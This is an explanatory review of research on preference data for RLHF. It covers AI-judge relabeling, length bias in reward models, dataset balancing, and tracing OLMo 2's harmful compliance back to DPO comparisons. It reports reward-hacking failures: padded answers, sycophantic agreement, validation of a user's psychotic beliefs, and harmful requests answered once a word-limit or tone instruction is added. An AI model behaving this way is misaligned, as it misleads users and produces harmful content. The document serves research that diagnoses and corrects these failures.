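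So GPT-4 was not choosing responses by length alone. In some of the judge's 90 "errors" in favour of the longer response in the worked example, that response might have contained more of what the user needed, and a hurried rater might have missed it. If so, the judge's preference for longer responses partly corrects mistakes in the human labels.

The split doesn't fully justify the judge's preference for longer answers, however. More information isn't always more useful, and entropy rises with length even when the extra material is unwanted. In one example from Hu and colleagues, a user asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer with several hundred words of reasoning, while people preferred the shorter one. To correct for length, Hu and colleagues compared responses only with others in the same length range. By this measure, models trained with DPO still improved on their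 starting points, but by less than the ordinary win rate had suggested.

### Training on human and AI labels

In early work on training with an AI judge's labels, Li and colleagues used ChatGPT's rankings for 18,500 prompts to train a reward model, then applied RLHF to a 13-billion-parameter model. People compared the trained model with the starting model on 240 test prompts and marked each answer as satisfactory or not. Although the trained model won 58.1% of the comparisons, its share of satisfactory answers fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. Its answers were more detailed and better presented, but more of them were wrong.

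This happened because many of the labels were wrong. When people checked samples, ChatGPT was right on 78% of open questions but only 56% of mathematics problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, where it tended to reward detail and style. Li and colleagues then had ChatGPT check final answers against a key before comparing anything else. Label accuracy rose to 80% for mathematics and 82% for multiple choice. The retrained model gave satisfactory answers 65.0% of the time and still won 56.9% of its comparisons.

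These changes in satisfaction are small. The original drop is 11 prompts out of 240, and the gap between the two trained models is 16 prompts. The improved version also trained on an extra 1,000 harmful prompts, so answer checking may not account for all of the improvement. Mathematics answers did not improve. The experiment shows that a judge's errors can affect the finished model, but because no model was trained on human labels, it does not show whether those labels would have worked better.

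Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI labels more directly in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They had Gemini 3 Flash relabel 155,577 Arena comparisons and trained small reward models on samples of the human and AI labels. The model trained on 45,000 human labels predicted held-out preferences better than the one trained on 110,000 AI labels. Training on both sets together worked better than training on the AI labels alone, but no better than training on the human labels alone.

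The held-out preferences were a curated selection of Arena votes, so a reward model trained on the human labels would score better on them if it had learned the voters' shared mistakes. The result shows that Gemini's labels differ from the voters' in ways that more data does not average out, but it cannot show which labels were wrong.

Driss and colleagues then used a small target set of a few thousand trusted comparisons to learn a weight for each training example. They did this by calculating how slightly increasing the weight would change the trained model's loss on the target set. With these weights, the AI labels worked nearly as well as the human ones, and the combined set worked better than either alone. Many of the judge's labels were therefore useful, and the target set was enough to identify them.

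Which labels produce the better model can also depend on the training method, so a result from one method may not hold for another. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) replaced the labels in HH-RLHF with those of a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, and had people compare the resulting chatbots. With IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss function, the model trained on the probe's labels won 76.2% of comparisons against the model trained on the original 50,000 labels, but with ordinary DPO it lost.

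### Separating the two effects

Relabeling with an AI judge removes human errors but can add the judge's own. Researchers can separate these effects by repeating the whole experiment with judges from unrelated model families, ideally ones with opposite known biases. If the trained model pads its responses less whether the judge favours or penalizes long responses, the judges' length biases probably don't explain the change.

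Pooling the judges into a single vote is weaker because judges don't err independently. If they did, three judges that each mislabel 10% of comparisons would produce a majority label that is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Lukassen and colleagues found that the 2026 language models and the cheap judges changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups. If three judges shared the 90 errors favoring length in the worked example, a majority vote would keep all 90.

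An expert-labeled subset gives an estimate of D_correct. The developer can measure each bracket in the equation separately by training on the same comparisons three times, once each with the original, the judge's and the experts' labels. If the subset is too small to train on, it can still show which kind of response the judge's errors favor. In 200 comparisons from the worked example, the experts should find about 20 judge errors, 18 of them in favor of the longer response. If errors were equally likely to favor the longer or the shorter response, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 2,500 samples of 20 errors.

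The labels in the subset have to come from people whose judgement the developer trusts more than the original raters'. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) describes how to combine a small human-labeled dataset with a large AI-labeled one, and defines the judge's bias as any difference from the human preference. That definition suits a developer who wants to match people's preferences, but it would be circular in a test of rater error because it would count every human mistake as correct.

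The developer can also relabel only the comparisons that involve the suspect feature. To test whether raters mistakenly rewarded agreement, the developer would give the judge only comparisons between an answer that endorses a user's false belief and one that corrects it. The judge would get the correct answer and be asked only which response is factually right, much as in Li and colleagues' answer checks. All other labels stay human, so the judge's preferences about length and tone have less influence. As a control, the same judge would relabel an equal number of random comparisons with its usual general prompt. If training on those labels reduces agreement with wrong users just as much, the original labels on agreement were probably not the main cause.

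The model that relabels the data should not also score the result. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, had GPT-4o check the labels in four datasets, then reversed or removed the ones it disputed. They trained a Llama 3 8B model on each version with DPO. GPT-4o also compared the new models' answers with those of a model trained on the original labels. A separate reward model that had played no part in the cleaning scored the answers too.

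| Dataset | GPT-4o: reversed version wins or ties | Reward score, original labels | Reward score, disputed labels reversed | Reward score, disputed labels removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 57.0% | 6.00 | 5.77 | 6.11 |
| UltraFeedback | 58.5% | 4.11 | 3.99 | 4.19 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 62.5% | 6.32 | 5.75 | 6.93 |
| HelpSteer2 | 51.5% | 6.51 | 5.30 | 5.66 |

Adopting GPT-4o's labels looks harmless or helpful on all four datasets when GPT-4o is the judge. According to the separate reward model, it made the model worse on all four, while removing the disputed comparisons helped on three. Part of the contradiction arises because ties count as successes, so a model can score above 50% while losing more often than it wins. GPT-4o's agreement with its own labels cannot explain all the rest, because several cleaning methods that didn't use GPT-4o show the same split. The separate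 reward model may also be biased. Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 50 HH-RLHF prompts and found significant agreement, but only for a version of the data that a committee of reward models had cleaned. The comparison did not cover the models trained on GPT-4o's own labels, which most needed a human check.

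## Balancing preference data by response length

RLHF usually makes a chatbot's answers longer, and one suspected cause is that raters prefer longer answers. A developer can test this without changing any labels. If raters chose the longer response more often than the shorter one, the developer removes some of the comparisons the longer response won, so that each wins equally often, and then retrains. Singhal, Xu and colleagues did this with three datasets in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). The reward model's preference for length disappeared on two and barely changed on the third.

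### Reward and length before balancing

The three datasets get their labels in different ways. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote one response from a prompt designed to make it helpful and another from a prompt designed to make it unhelpful, and the first counts as preferred without anyone comparing the two.

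The longer response won 55.7% of the comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They generated eight answers to each prompt, scored them, and measured the correlation between score and length. The correlation averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

Labels that only slightly favor longer responses can produce a strong correlation between length and reward model score. A 55.7% win rate for the longer response corresponds to a score lead of only ln(55.7/44.3), or 0.23. But the correlation also depends on how much other features affect the score. The WebGPT reward model matched only 61.5% of held-out labels, so it had learned little besides length. Even a small reward for length could then account for about half the variation in its scores (the correlation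 of 0.72, squared, is 0.52).

RLHF with these reward models lengthened answers in all three settings, most on WebGPT, from 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 230. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared those from before and after RLHF within each band. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD, and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the maximum length.

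They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. An AI judge preferred the resulting chatbots to the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% after ordinary RLHF. The judge's bias toward long answers cannot explain all of this, because on WebGPT and RLCD, taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer text but won only 48% and 52% of the time.

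### What balancing changed

Singhal and colleagues balanced a dataset by sorting its comparisons into 10-token bins according to how much longer or shorter the preferred response was than the rejected one. For example, if the preferred response was 20 to 29 tokens longer in 300 comparisons and 20 to 29 tokens shorter in 200, they would drop 100 of the 300. After they did this for every bin, the longer response was preferred as often as the shorter one, whatever the difference in length.

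| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of reward with length, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Reward model accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Answer length before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| After RLHF, original data | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| After RLHF, balanced data | training failed | 148 | 82 |
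| Balanced chatbot's win rate against the original one | – | 57% | 44% |

The result is clearest on Stack, where the correlation fell to about zero and the chatbot's answers became shorter than they had been before RLHF. The AI judge still preferred these answers to those of the chatbot trained on the original data.

The WebGPT result is hard to interpret because the reward model's accuracy of 52.6% on about 1,600 test comparisons is barely distinguishable from guessing. RLHF with this reward model failed. A reward model that scores at random has no correlation with length either, so balancing may have removed the preference for length only because it removed nearly everything the model had learned.

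Balancing the RLCD data by length hardly changed the correlation between reward score and length, but RLHF then added 23 tokens to the average answer instead of 35. Another edit added comparisons in which a rejected answer to the right question beats a preferred answer to a different question, which teaches relevance and is unrelated to length. This lowered the correlation on RLCD from 0.67 to 0.43, yet the chatbot's answers grew to 112 tokens. The correlation is therefore a poor predictor of how long a chatbot's answers will become. One reason is that it measures how consistently the score rises with length, not how much reward each extra token earns.

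Accuracy is lower on all three datasets partly because the longer response is still preferred more often in the held-out comparisons. A reward model that stops using length therefore loses a cue that would help it on this test. Always choosing the longer response would score about 56% on WebGPT, which is higher than the balanced model's accuracy.

Singhal and colleagues report no control in which the same number of comparisons was removed at random. Balancing had to remove at least 11% of the comparisons in WebGPT, 19% in Stack and 26% in RLCD to reduce the number of wins for longer responses to the number of losses. Removing a fifth of Stack at random would be unlikely to change a correlation from 0.55 to −0.09, so the missing control matters little for that result. It matters more for the accuracy figures, which might have fallen somewhat after any deletion. The significance tests account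 only for the choice of test prompts, not for variation between training runs.

### Easy and hard comparisons

Singhal and colleagues suggest that a few easy comparisons may dominate what a reward model learns. If so, the model can learn to prefer longer responses even when the dataset is balanced by length overall.

Suppose a dataset has 50 easy comparisons, in which the longer response wins 40 times, and 50 hard ones, in which it wins 10 times. The longer response plainly contains something the shorter one lacks in the easy comparisons, but contains a mistake in the hard ones, and the mistake is different each time. Because the longer response wins 50 of the 100 comparisons overall, balancing by length would not change this dataset.

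A reward model with a single score for length, ℓ, would learn nothing from the balanced data, because the two halves cancel. A real model has many other ways to fit the hard comparisons, including memorising some of them, or it may fail to fit them. Either way, they may affect what it learns about length less than the easy comparisons do. The table shows the result if each hard comparison has a fraction of the weight of an easy one. The last column uses the idealised RLHF formula with β = 2 and a starting model that writes the long version half the time.

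| Weight of each hard comparison | Weighted wins for longer | Weighted wins for shorter | Score lead for length, ℓ | Long answers after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 30 | 0.41 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 42 | 18 | 0.85 | 84% |
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 1.39 | 94% |

At a weight of 0.2, the balanced dataset produces as strong a preference as a dataset in which the longer response wins 70% of the time.

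To look for this in real data, Singhal and colleagues trained each reward model for five passes and recorded how much higher it scored the preferred response than the other one in every training comparison. They defined the model's confidence in a comparison as the average of this difference over all passes after the first. Confidence stayed near zero for most comparisons, so the model never really learned them. The preferred response was usually the longer one where confidence was high, and usually the shorter one where confidence was strongly negative, meaning that the model was confidently wrong. When the model scored two responses very differently, it therefore tended to give the longer one the higher score, whether or not that was the preferred response.

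Large score gaps in favour of longer responses are consistent with easy comparisons being the source of the reward model's preference for length, but do not establish it. A reward model that favours length for any other reason would also produce these gaps.

As a better test, Singhal and colleagues trained new reward models on only the low-confidence comparisons, about half of each dataset. If the easy comparisons were the main source of the bias, the correlation should have collapsed. It fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. Easy comparisons probably explain part of the bias on Stack and little of it on the other two.

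### Features that come with length

Longer responses differ from shorter ones in many ways besides length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists surface features that reward models can favour, including paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks. *CoLD* (2025), which studies reward models that score individual steps of a mathematical solution, also lists redundant phrasing and wordy transitions.

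Balancing by length does not remove a preference for features that longer responses tend to have, such as more paragraphs. Suppose the response with more paragraphs usually wins in a balanced dataset, whether or not it is longer. The reward model then learns to favour responses with more paragraphs. Among the chatbot's new answers, those with more paragraphs are mostly longer, so reward correlates with length again.

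This could explain why the bias survived on RLCD. RLCD labels each response by the prompt that produced it, so anything the "helpful" prompt changed can predict the label. A response meant to be helpful is probably warmer and more forthcoming than others of the same length, and a chatbot that learns to write that way will usually write longer responses. Singhal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

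A model can also learn a preference for length from balanced data when a second feature offsets it. Suppose that in every hard comparison among the 100 above, the longer answer goes off topic and the model can detect this. Let h be the score for going off topic. The easy comparisons give ℓ = ln(40/10) = 1.39. The hard ones give ℓ + h = ln(10/40) = −1.39, so h = −2.77. This model gives every comparison full weight, yet it still scores the longer of two on-topic answers 1.39 points higher. To prevent this, the developer would have to balance length separately among comparisons with and without an off-topic answer, which requires knowing about the second feature in advance.

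*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward as unbiased if changing only the response's length would not change the reward. An unbiased reward must be statistically independent of length, but independence does not guarantee that a reward is unbiased. A reward model might add points for length on technical questions and subtract as many in casual chat. Its overall correlation with length would be zero, but after RLHF, technical answers would still be too long and casual ones too short. The correlation of −0.09 on Stack therefore does not prove that the reward model ignored length.

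### The pretrained model underneath

A reward model starts as a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, and some of its preferences may come from that training. Researchers can test this by training reward models from different base models on the same comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using the same settings for two small base models, Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 2 2B.

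One study measured reward models' values rather than their response to length. It had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the rankings of words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", with those of words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". Reward models built on Llama ranked the achievement words higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked the relationship words higher. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, before any training on comparisons.

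When the two reward models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed for about a third of the run and then stopped narrowing. Christian and colleagues also trained the models on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. More data shrank the gap, and the two models came close together at roughly 100,000 comparisons. In a further test, 100,000 comparisons were not enough to close the gap between Qwen, a model family from Alibaba, and either of the others.

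This experiment shows that a reward model gets some of its preferences from its base model as well as from comparisons, and that it keeps more of the base model's preferences when the dataset is small. Balancing shrinks the dataset, so it could have the same effect. But favouring "love" over "freedom" in a one-word answer is very different from favouring 200 words over 100, and Christian and colleagues did not test whether reward models inherit a preference for length from their base models. One could test this directly by training reward models from several base models on the same balanced comparisons and measuring how strongly each favours longer responses.

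### Later remedies

Later researchers tried to remove length bias without discarding comparisons. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this by adding new comparisons. They studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they made pairs of responses that differed mainly in that feature and asked people which they preferred. Four reward models disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time, averaged over the five features.

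The same four models had all trained on one collection of comparisons, in which responses with some of these features tended to win. When only one response used a list, for example, it won 65.5% of the time. The models favored the features more than people did. Across the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated with the reward model's choice at +0.36 on average, and with people's at −0.12.

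As a remedy, they took comparisons in which neither response showed the feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to include it. The preferred response then counted as better than the rewritten one, which might be a padded version of the rejected response, for instance. They fine-tuned the reward models on these comparisons, along with some from Chatbot Arena. The models' average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, and their scores on a general reward-model benchmark barely changed.

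Almost all of this improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. For length it fell by only 3.4. Disagreement rose for list formatting, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the models had not originally favoured either feature more than people did. The design makes overcorrection likely because the feature appears only in the rejected response of every new comparison, which makes the new data unbalanced in the other direction.

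Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, changed how the reward model learns from the data, not the data itself. They trained an ordinary reward model, then trained a small second network to predict the reward model's scores from length alone. They then alternated between training the two, with the reward model trained to fit the labels while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the second network's predictions.

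In the second network's predictions, reward rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. Adding 20 tokens therefore raises reward much more for a 40-token answer than for a 300-token one. Singhal and colleagues would put both cases in the same bin, because they bin only by difference in length.

Zhao and colleagues trained on 30,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. The table shows how often each reward model picked the preferred response when it was the longer of the two and when it was the shorter.

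| Reward model | Preferred response longer | Preferred response shorter | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary training | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, bias fitting | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the gap between the two cases shrank from 24 points to 8 for Qwen and from 33 to 3 for Gemma. Zhao and colleagues then used the reward models to relabel 8,000 comparisons and trained chatbots on the relabeled data with DPO. With bias fitting, answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 254 for Qwen and 189 instead of 267 for Gemma. Length-adjusted win rates against the starting model rose by about 4 points for Qwen and 2 for Gemma.

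### From rewarding length to penalising it

Several leading reward models now have the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. It then padded the correct solution to an average of 477 words without changing the answer. A reward model that ignored length would prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often with or without the padding.

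| Reward model | Picks the correct solution, concise | Picks the correct solution, padded | Correlation of reward with length on REWARDBENCH 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |
| Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |

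The oldest model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones and preferred the longer text. The four newer models chose a short wrong solution more often when the correct one was long than when it was short. Poor writing in the padded versions might explain a lower score, but it doesn't justify preferring a wrong solution.

The three Skywork models share a training pipeline but have different base models. Padding lowered all three models' scores, by 12, 14 and 7.5 points, so the base model may affect the size of the drop. Each base has only one trained model, so some of that difference could be chance variation between runs.

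Fein and colleagues connect the penalty to the newer models' training data, which the developers had curated to remove a preference for wordy responses. That is plausible, but nobody trained the same models on uncurated data for comparison. It is also unclear whether these models are biased against length in general. The last column of the table shows that all of them gave longer responses higher scores on average on the varied prompts of *REWARDBENCH 2*. Longer responses to those prompts may be better, or the models may treat length differently in mathematics.

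Overcorrection also appears when developers change the training objective. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested a length-penalized version of DPO on MultiPref. The penalty removed 77 to 89% of the length that ordinary DPO added, but the trained model then preferred the shorter of two responses.

A length penalty can also make a model overconfident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with one of the Skywork reward models and subtracted points for every token. They used three penalty strengths, including zero, with four random seeds for each. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest. Over the same range, the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, because hedging takes extra words and the penalty discourages it. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open answers, fell from 56%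 to 41%. RLHF without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

In the same experiment, the model became no more likely to give in to a user's wrong suggestion. But Lamparth and colleagues found a link between length and agreement in 14,375 answers from eight models to people describing a personal conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were 125 characters shorter on average. Training against length could therefore encourage sycophancy in some settings, and a developer who measured only length would not notice.

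### What balancing can establish about the data

On RLCD, the reward model still preferred longer responses after balancing removed their surplus of wins, so it did not need that surplus to learn the preference. The remaining comparisons could still have taught it through tone, formatting or a minority of easy cases. The bias would then be overdetermined, meaning that the same comparisons could teach it in more than one way.

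If a length bias remains after balancing, that also does not show that it came from the base model. A bias from the base model should appear whatever the labels reward. Singhal and colleagues trained one reward model on labels for harmlessness instead of helpfulness, and its rewards had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. RLHF with that model did not lengthen answers. The prompts and responses also differed, so the comparison is not clean, but it suggests that the preference for length depends heavily on what the labels reward.

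The labels alone don't determine the outcome either. Zhao and colleagues kept the same comparisons and base models, changed only the training objective, and removed most of the bias from their reward models. A developer could therefore be right that padding comes from the data and still have good reason to fix it somewhere else, such as in the training objective.

Like other retraining tests, balancing cannot show whether the raters were wrong. Zhao and colleagues point out that users sometimes ask for longer answers. On Stack, the balanced data produced shorter answers that an AI judge preferred, which is some evidence that upvoters had overvalued length. On WebGPT, the reward model learned almost nothing once length stopped predicting the label. The raters may have relied on length, or the better answers may have been longer so consistently that dropping comparisons could not separate quality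 from length.

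## OLMo 2: deleting and reversing comparisons linked to harmful compliance

In 2026 Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, tried both deleting and reversing the same comparisons, and retrained the chatbot itself. Movva and colleagues had only reversed Arena votes, and had tested the effect only on the reward model. Researchers usually test methods for tracing behaviour to data by planting bad examples in a dataset and checking whether the method finds them. Xiao and Aranguri instead studied a failure that had arisen in ordinary training, where nobody knew which examples were responsible.

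### A failure that appeared during DPO

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one after SFT and one after subsequent DPO, along with the training data. Both versions refuse a plainly worded harmful request. If the user adds an instruction about form, such as a word limit or a tone, the SFT version still refuses but the DPO version often complies. For one harmful request, the DPO version complied in 95 of 100 responses when the user set a word limit and in none without it. The SFT version never complied.

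To measure the failure, Xiao and Aranguri searched LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real conversations with chatbots, for harmful requests with an added instruction of this kind. They took 120 requests, generated 100 responses to each, and had GPT-5-mini score the responses for harm. The rate of harmful responses rose sharply from the SFT version to the DPO version, and it rose even more in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

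### Matching comparisons to a change in behaviour

The attribution method uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. For a prompt that the SFT version refused and the DPO version answered, Xiao and Aranguri fed both responses through the SFT version, averaged the activations over each response, and subtracted the refusal's average from the compliant response's. The resulting vector, b, represents the change in behaviour.

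They then did the same for every comparison in the DPO data, subtracting the rejected response's average from the preferred one's to get a vector d. The comparison's score is the cosine similarity between the two:

cos(b, d) = (b · d) / (|b| |d|)

The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. A high score means the comparison rewards roughly the change that DPO produced.

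A vector from a single prompt would also carry that prompt's subject matter, so Xiao and Aranguri averaged over many prompts. They had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that only the DPO version complied with, and only when the instruction was added. To check the averaged vector, they added it to the SFT version's activations during generation. The SFT version began to comply with harmful requests that had an added instruction but hardly changed on those without one, so the vector seems to capture this specific failure rather than a general tendency to comply.

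They compared this ranking with two others. One ranked comparisons by how much more toxic the preferred response was than the other response, using scores from GPT-5-mini as an AI judge. The other adapted LESS, a gradient method related to influence functions, and took the 150 prompts as its target.

Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The $30 does not include finding the 150 prompts, which required scoring 3.2 million responses (100 for each of 8,000 requests, from two versions of the model, with and without the instruction). The gradient method also needs those prompts, but the judge doesn't.

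### What happened after retraining

For each ranking, Xiao and Aranguri edited the top-ranked comparisons and reran DPO from the SFT version. They tried edits of different sizes, up to 30,000 of the 378,000 comparisons (8%). In a separate experiment, they dropped all the data from four of the 20 language models that had written the responses.

| Edit | Fall in harmful responses | Other effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
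| Delete the top 30,000 | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Reverse the top 30,000 | 78% | The same, and a small drop in school mathematics |
| Drop all data from four source models | 84% | No significant change in school mathematics |

The first two rows use the activation ranking, which beat the other two rankings at this size. With the smallest edit, 3,000 comparisons, the judge and the gradient method did better. The activation method may therefore be worse than the others at picking out the few most important comparisons but better at finding a broad set of them. The results also held for prompts with two added instructions drawn from a more varied pool, although that check used only 10 prompts.

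Xiao and Aranguri also tested random deletion as a control, and targeted deletion lowered the failure further. They plot the control's result but don't give the number, so it is hard to say exactly how much of the 63% fall depends on which comparisons they chose. They describe no such control for reversal. Swapping 8% of labels at random would shrink any feature's winning margin by about 16%, which is probably too little to account for the 78% fall.

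The write-up also does not state how many models they trained for each condition, so the variation between runs is unknown. The number of edits makes it somewhat less likely that a lucky run explains the result. Three rankings, three sizes and two kinds of edit make 18 edited datasets, each with its own training run, and deletion reduced the failure under all three rankings. The evidence for this reduction is stronger than the evidence for differences between the rankings.

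The 84% is the largest figure, but it is harder to interpret. Xiao and Aranguri looked for source models whose preferred responses often appeared near the top of a ranking, then dropped every comparison containing a response from any of the four worst. If the 20 models had contributed equally, the chance that neither response came from those four would be (16/20) × (15/19), or 63%, so this edit would have removed more than a third of the dataset. Because DPO produced the failure, training on a third fewer comparisons might reduce it regardless of which ones were removed. The right control would drop four source models at random.

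Another problem is that the 84% is the best of four results. Xiao and Aranguri tried four rankings here, and each gave a different set of four models. The 84% came from a variant of the activation method that compares each training example with all 150 vectors separately and keeps the highest similarity.

### Were the labels wrong?

Xiao and Aranguri take the success of reversal as a sign that the data contained systematically mislabeled comparisons. But reversal also trains the model to refuse, whether or not the original labels were mistakes. Deletion cut the failure rate to 37% of its original level. If training on the reversed labels cut the remaining rate by the same proportion, the rate would fall to 0.37 × 0.37 = 0.14 of its original level, a drop of 86%. Reversal produced a smaller drop of 78%, so the extra refusal training is enough to explain the result.

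An experiment on a later model suggests that refusal training may be especially effective at this stage. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) trained the SFT version of OLMo 3 7B with DPO on 16,000 comparisons, once with the original labels and once with every label swapped. The swapped labels made the model more inclined to refuse. They also changed its behaviour more than the original labels did, although both runs used the same responses. It seems easier to make an SFT model that already refuses harmful requests refuse more than to make it refuse less, which is another reason reversal could work better than deletion.

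Ai2's labeling method also makes it harder to say whether a label is a mistake. Several models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. Ai2 used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred response and picked the rejected response at random from the rest. GPT-4o therefore did not have to compare a refusal directly with a compliant answer. If the rubric gave enough weight to following instructions, GPT-4o could have applied it correctly and still given a compliant answer the top score, in which case the fault would lie in the rubric.

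The examples also don't all look like errors. The five highest-ranked comparisons involve crude or sexually explicit comic fiction, or mockery of a public figure's looks, and developers differ over how much of that a chatbot should refuse. At the other end of the ranking, one preferred response refuses to write a sarcastic critique of the plot holes in a children's television programme. That label, which trained the model to refuse, is at least as easy to call a mistake as the labels on the top five.

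The deletion result is better evidence about the data than the reversal result. Deleting the comparisons linked to harmful compliance had a larger effect than deleting random ones, so some of them helped cause the failure, whether or not they were mislabeled.

### What deletion left behind

When Xiao and Aranguri deleted the top 30,000 comparisons, the harmful response rate fell by 63%. Some of the remaining harmful responses may not come from the DPO data, because the 63% is measured against the total rate, which includes any harmful responses the SFT version already gave. For example, if the rate was 4% after SFT and 24% after DPO, a 63% fall would leave about 9%, and deletion would have undone about three quarters of the 20-point increase.

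The rest could come from comparisons that the ranking missed. The failure occurs only when the prompt includes an added instruction about format, so harmless comparisons may contribute to it. If responses that keep to a word limit win often enough against ones that ignore it, the model could learn to put such instructions above everything else in the prompt, including reasons to refuse. Xiao and Aranguri tried a judge that scored both obedience to instructions and toxicity, and it worked no better than one that scored toxicity alone. But that judge gave harmless exchanges a neutral score, so it would not have found these comparisons. Deleting harmless comparisons about format would test the idea directly.

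The dataset also contained many comparisons in which the preferred response was the opposite of what the model learned to do. Xiao and Aranguri calculated the similarity between random prompts and random training comparisons, then grouped those with similar patterns. Two groups contained harmful requests that the SFT version refused and the DPO version answered. The preferred responses in the training comparisons complied in one group and refused in the other, but the model became more compliant on the prompts in both.

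A ranking of training examples can explain only so much about a behaviour. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* points out that every behaviour has a highest-scoring example and a lowest-scoring one, and the scores do not show why examples like the first outweighed examples like the second. In one case, OLMo 3 had learned during DPO to validate a user's psychotic beliefs. The highest-scoring comparison favoured going along with a user, as expected, but the lowest-scoring one favoured refusal just as clearly.

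Deleting the comparisons that counteract a failure can make it worse. The same study trained OLMo 3 on only the less safe half of a set of comparisons about helpfulness, and the model became less safe than one trained on the full set. So the other half had limited the change without preventing it. A developer who deletes everything that mentions a harmful request would also delete these counteracting comparisons.

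### Predicting the change before training

Xiao and Aranguri started from a known failure and searched for data that could explain it. Such a search will always rank some comparison first, whether or not it caused the failure, so retraining is needed to test the explanation. Another check is to use only the dataset and the model before DPO to predict what DPO will change, then compare the prediction with the trained model.

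Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used Dolci, the set of about 260,000 comparisons that Ai2 used for OLMo 3, to predict how DPO would change a model's responses. They began with Llama 3.1 8B after SFT and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations, so that the features came from a version of the model that DPO would train. They grouped features that tend to appear together and based the prediction on how much more often each group appeared in preferred responses than in rejected ones. They then compared the features in the model's responses before and after DPO.

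The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58%. This task is harder, partly because a kind of prompt often makes up only about 0.1% of the data, or about 260 comparisons. Both tests used prompts from Dolci itself, so they did not measure how well the predictions hold on new prompts.

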